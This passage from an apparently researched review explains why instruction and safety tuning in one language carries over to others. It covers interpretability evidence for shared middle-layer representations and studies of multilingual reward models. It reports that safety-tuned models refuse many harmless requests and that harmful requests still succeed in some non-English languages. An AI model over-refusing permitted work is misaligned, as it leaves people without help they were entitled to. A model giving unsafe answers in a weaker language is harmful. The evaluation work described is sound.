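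On ordinary questions, explicit refusals are much rarer. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages and collected 400 answers per language from each. Only 16 of GPT-4o's 3,600 answers were refusals, but 14 of those were in two African languages, with six in Swahili (1.5%) and eight in Zulu (2.0%). It refused none in English or German. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

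Adding multilingual safety data can reduce harmful answers but increase unnecessary refusals. Neuwinger and colleagues tuned Olmo 3 7B on refusals and harmless answers in many languages, along with general instructions. Its rate of unsafe answers on the multilingual HarmBench set fell from 21.5% to 4.3%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. DPO on the model's own responses then lowered these rates to 2.9% and 19.8%. Across their experiments, languages left out of the training improved almost as much as those included. This is good evidence that safety training transfers between languages, though the training data covered many languages instead of English alone.

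### Refusals that appear and refusals to rely on

English-only training reduced the larger Llama's harmful answers in Slovenian from 73.3% to 19.8%. Refusals had carried over to a language with no refusal examples, but they were unreliable, since about one harmful request in five still succeeded. An average over languages is little help in judging reliability, because a person seeking a harmful answer needs only one language in which the model will give it.

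Olmo gave no unsafe answers to 200 English requests, but its true rate of unsafe answers to similar requests could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Establishing a rate below that in Swahili would take more Swahili requests and annotators who can read the replies. Test items about local dangers need to be written separately, because a translated set may not include them.

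A refusal test result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Lemofouet and colleagues cite experiments in which teaching a model a new language weakened its refusals, even though the training data was harmless. A developer who adds a language after safety training therefore has to retest refusals in the languages where the model had already passed.

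## Why training in one language changes behaviour in others

Jan Leike, a lead on the InstructGPT project, later wrote on Twitter that its models had learned to follow instructions in other languages although OpenAI had trained them almost exclusively on English. "We still don't know why," he added, and he wished someone would figure it out. In an online discussion of his remark, some people thought there was little to explain. They gave different reasons, which would predict different failures.

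### Red cars and blue cars

One participant argued that following instructions is the natural thing to learn from examples of it, just as nobody would be surprised if an AI system that had learned to drive red cars could also drive blue ones. The participant contrasted this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learns to run to a coin that always sits in the same spot. The agent may have learned to reach either the coin or the spot, and the only way to tell is to move the coin. The participant could see only one plausible lesson in the English instructions, but admitted that this might be hindsight.

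Experiments have since shown that a model can also learn to answer every request in English. In Marchisio and colleagues' test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 assistant never answered a Korean prompt entirely in Korean, though its base model usually stayed in the language of the prompt. Another participant objected that a new language is a bigger change than a new colour, because it changes the code the instruction is written in. A model must be unable to follow instructions in some codes, so the puzzle is why learning to follow them in English also works for German.

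The first participant replied that the model could already write competent German before tuning, so its ability to follow German instructions needs no separate explanation. The objector mostly accepted this on realising how much non-English text the model had seen in pretraining. But having an ability does not determine when a model uses it. GPT-3 could write French, yet it responded to the request for a frog story with more writing exercises. Tuning on English examples changed how the model responded to French requests, although it could have produced a model that acts as an assistant in English and only continues text in French. Refusals can differ between languages in this way. Olmo 3.1 gave no unsafe answers to HarmBench requests in English, but it understood the translated requests well enough to answer some of them unsafely.

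A model may use much of the same internal machinery for every language, and preference training may mostly alter that machinery, while language-specific parts continue to convert text into and out of it. There is now good evidence that languages share internal machinery, but much less evidence that tuning acts mainly on this shared, more abstract part. The explanation also leaves open why tuned models tend to fall back on the same few answers.

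### From text to features and back

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. Researchers call a pattern in this internal activity a feature if it reliably appears with something recognisable, such as French text or the idea of smallness.

On the shared-representation account, the early layers combine the tokens of a French request into words and convert the words into features, many of which the same request in English would also produce. The middle layers determine how to respond, and the late layers turn the result into French words. Tuning on English examples changes how the middle layers process a request for a story. A French request for a story reaches them in a similar form, so they process it similarly.

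A single artificial neuron shows why overlap matters. Suppose its output is w · h, the hidden state h weighted by adjustable numbers w. A training step that raises the output for an English request adds a small multiple of the English hidden state to w:

w → w + η h_English

The neuron's output for the French request then changes by η (h_English · h_French), although the training used no French. If both hidden states have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the French output changes 80% as much as the English one. With a similarity of 0.1, it changes 10% as much. A real network has billions of weights and many layers, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that transfer can be partial and that it depends on how much the hidden states overlap where tuning changes the weights.

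The overlap between languages inside a model seems to develop during pretraining. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) tracked models through this stage and found that their internal representations of different languages became increasingly aligned, as particular neurons came to respond to the same concept in several languages. The paper connects this with compression, because a network with limited capacity can save space by storing a concept once instead of once per language. Similarities between languages also make this sharing easier. Even models trained separately on two languages often arrange their words in such similar patterns that researchers can match them and derive a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples.

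### English words in the middle of Llama 2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues looked for the shared stage inside Llama 2 in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). They gave the model prompts with one obvious next word, for example four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur* and a blank for the Chinese word for "flower". Normally, only the last layer's hidden state is converted into a probability for every token. The researchers also converted the hidden states of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see which word the model would have produced if it had stopped at each layer.

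In the 80-layer version of Llama 2, the first 40 layers gave nearly uniform probabilities over the whole vocabulary. From layer 41 to 70, the English word "flower" was more probable than the Chinese word, which overtook it only in the last ten layers. The same pattern appeared in the smaller versions, in German, French and Russian, and in a task in which the model filled a gap in a sentence.

Wendler and colleagues argue that Llama 2 works with concepts, and reject the view that it translates into English, thinks and translates back. In their view, these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because the model was trained on so much English. Much of the hidden state in the middle layers pointed in directions that have no bearing on the next token, so it contained far more than an English word. The logit lens can only represent a hidden state with words from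 the vocabulary, so it will show a concept near "flower" as English. The evidence comes from very simple tasks with single-word answers.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to ordinary text and more models. Across 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations, a sentence and its translation had more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. This held even for BLOOM, whose pretraining data has no dominant language. From about layer 17 to layer 31 of Llama 3, hidden states for Chinese Wikipedia text were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, English text instead passed through a stage closer to Chinese. The dominant pretraining language, whether or not it is English, therefore seems to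 influence the shared stage.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the model uses these similar hidden states or whether they are only a by-product. They took the difference between Llama 3's hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the hidden states while the model was continuing Spanish or Chinese text. The continuations became more positive, or more negative when the researchers reversed the difference. The English words generally worked about as well as Spanish or Chinese ones, with little loss of fluency. A change derived from English therefore altered behaviour in another language, and this explanation of transfer assumes that English-only tuning does the same.

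The same study found related effects in code. After a comma in a Python list, the representations in Llama 2's middle layers were closer to the English word "and" than to the token that came next. A stage shared by code and English would also help explain how InstructGPT learned to follow instructions about code from very few examples.

### The opposite of small

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, traces the features that a finished assistant, Claude 3.5 Haiku, uses to complete "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Anthropic's researchers identified features for smallness, opposites and largeness, and others that track the language of the prompt. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions.

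The researchers then replaced the model's features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the features that track the prompt's language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The evidence is limited because the synonym swap needed about six times the features' normal strength. The method also could not trace one important step, in which the model changes which earlier words it attends to.

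The researchers measured how general the sharing is by recording which features were active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translation, then dividing the number active in both by the number active in either. If each version activates 100 features and 60 are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. Overlap was highest in the middle layers. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, and the difference was especially clear for languages with different scripts. This suggests that transfer should improve with model size, though Krasnodębska and colleagues found that English refusal training transferred to other languages less well in the larger of their two Llama models.

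Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later noticed that the overlap in features between a text and its translation grows with the length of the text. To check whether a skewed measure caused this, for example because more features switch on by accident in longer texts, they compared first and last sentences from the same paragraphs. Last sentences overlapped more with their translations than first sentences did, while among unrelated sentences, first sentences overlapped more. They think this means the model builds up a fuller representation of meaning as it reads, but they describe the work as preliminary.

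Outsiders do not know Claude 3.5 Haiku's training mix, so they cannot use it to test whether sharing between languages depends on English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages, from 0 (active in only one) to 1 (equally active in all). In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end, whatever the share of English. A model trained on only the other four languages had the same pattern.

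English is therefore not necessary for a shared stage, at least in models with about 178 million parameters. Depth may be necessary, because the profile did not appear in the researchers' four-layer models, where all layers scored about the same.

### What tuning changes

If languages already share circuits in the base model, instruction tuning does not have to create the link between them. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared five base models, including Llama 2 7B, with their tuned versions. It measured how similar the circuits for subject–verb agreement ("the dog runs" but "the dogs run") were across languages. Tuning changed that similarity only slightly, increasing it in some cases and decreasing it in others. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had also found evidence that models use one circuit for the same grammatical process in English and Chinese. Grammar is a narrow case, and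 these results don't show which part of a model makes it answer a request instead of continuing it.

*Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) addresses that question more directly by examining the changes that tuning makes. It compares two sets of LoRA matrices, one trained on a task in English and the other on the same task in the target language. It tests whether the two lie in one connected region of low error, so that a blend of them would still do the task well. The paper concludes from three models, three tasks and four target languages that transfer involves both encoding the input, which is specific to each language, and combining meanings, which is not. Training aimed at particular layers can address each part separately.

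That division matches Han and colleagues' results in Korean, where an English-tuned model had learned the tasks but had trouble reading the instructions. Miao and colleagues' work on refusals is also consistent with it, because they reduced unsafe answers by training only parts of the network that languages share. But the tasks in the LoRA comparison were mathematics, question answering and judging how two sentences relate. No one has yet identified the shared component that changed GPT-3's output from French exercises to a French story.

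Another explanation is that tuning teaches the format of the test. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) tests whether fine-tuning and written step-by-step reasoning help models in the same way. If both mainly help a model fit its answers to the expected format, models that gain from one should gain equally from the other. The paper's results support that prediction and suggest that much apparent transfer is better alignment with the evaluation format. This could partly explain why BLOOM rose above random guessing after English tuning. The format explanation makes the transferred behaviour less impressive, but it doesn't explain how a format that a model learns in English carries over to other languages.

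### A right answer in the wrong language

The account explains InstructGPT's English reply to the Swedish frog prompt fairly well. If the content of an answer and its language depend on partly separate features, a model can get one right and the other wrong. Anthropic's third swap deliberately changed the language of an answer while keeping its meaning. Harrasse and colleagues similarly suppressed one language and substituted another by manipulating a small set of late-layer features that indicate the output language. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* studies models that accidentally switch language mid-reply, and likewise describes separate internal processes for maintaining the target language and representing meaning.

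When a model answers in the wrong language, that language is usually English, and the Transformer Circuits Thread study suggests why. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for largeness had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. Output in French or Chinese relied more on additional features specific to those languages. English is in effect the default, so the model produces it when the signal for another language is weak.

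English-only tuning could make this worse, because every correct answer in the training data is in English and so the tuning doesn't train the model to keep to another language. A little non-English data would provide that training, which could be why it also helped languages absent from the tuning data in Kew and colleagues' experiments. This explanation remains a conjecture until someone compares the language features before and after English-only tuning.

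Factual errors in answers written in the correct language are harder to explain. Chirkova and Nikoulina's model described the rules of American sports correctly in English but made them up in French, Portuguese and Russian. This should not happen if all factual knowledge sits in a stage fully shared across languages. In cases where a model succeeded on a prompt in English but failed on the same prompt in another language, Harrasse and colleagues found weakly active late-layer features and weaker groups of features in the middle layers. Languages evidently share knowledge only partly, so a question in French may draw on only some of the knowledge that the same question in English would.

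### Reward models that stay close to their starting point

Hong and colleagues used internal representations to explain why their English-trained reward models did so well in other languages. They took passages that exist in Spanish, Italian, Korean, Chinese and English, and recorded the model's last hidden state for each version. This gives five vectors per passage. They then calculated the singular values of the five, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of their main directions, and took the largest as a share of the total:

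f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

A higher f means the model represents the languages more uniformly. If all five vectors were identical, f would be 1, because one direction would describe them completely. If they were equally long and at right angles to one another, f would be 0.2. For two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the singular values are 1.34 and 0.45, so f is 0.75.

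The English-trained reward models stayed closest to the starting model on this measure. The Korean-trained ones moved furthest, towards more uniform representations, and the effect was stronger in Llama than in Qwen. Hong and colleagues conclude that English preference data does the least damage to the starting model's existing knowledge of languages.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the shared-representation account, in which similarity between languages helps, because it was measured at the last hidden state, after the middle layers where sharing is greatest. The measurement also compares only versions of the same passage, so it can't show whether the model represents meaning independently of language or has started to represent everything alike. Hong and colleagues assume the latter, a collapse that loses useful distinctions. Measuring whether different passages also became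 more alike would help show which explanation is right.

The link between representation collapse and accuracy is a correlation. Llama's representations collapsed more than Qwen's, and Llama also lost more accuracy from training in the target language, but the researchers did not test whether preserving a Korean-trained model's representations would restore its accuracy. Poor translations could have caused both the collapse and the lost accuracy, by forcing larger changes on the network and by teaching it misleading cues. The correlation is also imperfect, since Korean training changed Llama's representations most, but the Italian-trained Llama model fell furthest behind the English-trained one in its own language.

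Hong and colleagues also offer evidence that the starting representations were worth preserving. They compared the lengths of token vectors across languages. In OLMo-1B and SmolLM-1.7B, which were pretrained almost entirely on one language, the range of lengths for English tokens differed from the ranges for other languages, especially Korean and Chinese. In Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, the ranges were similar. This suggests, indirectly, that English reward data works because the starting model is already multilingual. Training reward models from OLMo-1B or SmolLM-1.7B would have tested that. *Reuse Your Rewards* instead attributes the success of reward models trained in another language to the summariser's difficulty in exploiting their quirks. Both explanations could be partly right.

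### Slavic languages and other poor predictors

Instruction tuning in Czech might help most in Slovak, since Czech and Slovak speakers largely understand each other. *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* tested this by tuning PaLM 2-S separately on seven Slavic languages and testing each model on the other six. Russian is East Slavic, Serbian, Croatian and Slovenian are South Slavic, and Polish, Slovak and Czech are West Slavic. Russian and Serbian use the Cyrillic script, and the others use the Latin script. Serbian and Croatian speakers also understand each other well.

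None of these relationships clearly predicted transfer. Croatian and Czech training helped Russian more than Serbian training did, even though Serbian shares a script with Russian. Slovak was the worst source for Czech. Russian and Czech tended to be the best sources overall. The result makes sense if tuning acts on features that all these languages share, because training on a close relative would then add little extra benefit. But the test covered only one language family and a model pretrained on hundreds of languages. Relatedness may still matter for a model that shares features less across languages, or between languages as different as Czech and Swahili.

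Results from reinforcement learning on puzzles only partly fit the idea that transfer is strongest between related languages. Spanish, a related language, was the best foreign training language for French. But Dobler and colleagues found that for two of their Qwen3 models, the best foreign training language for Chinese was Bengali, which is unrelated to Chinese and uses a different script.

Shaham and colleagues also asked whether tuning in a language transfers better if the model saw more of that language in pretraining. The correlation between a tuning language's share of the pretraining documents and the tuned model's average score in other languages was a weak 0.22. With only about a dozen languages, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.7.

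This figure concerns the language of the tuning data and is not evidence against the importance of exposure to the language people will use with the model. Shaham and colleagues note that performance in a language generally rises with its share of the pretraining data. Their own scores do not show this because they are relative to a reference model for each language, which may itself be poor.

Too little exposure to the target language limits transfer in both reading and writing. Harrasse and colleagues found that their models' first few layers reassembled Arabic words from small fragments, which delayed processing of the words' meaning. Llama 2's replies in its low-resource languages were mostly nonsense. In Dobler's puzzles, Telugu and Swahili gained least from training in other languages.

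Swahili was also a poor source in that study. Training on Swahili puzzles improved the other languages, but substantially less than training in other languages did. A very small pretraining share could make a language a worse source if the model struggles to read the training problems, even though a large share may not make it a better one.
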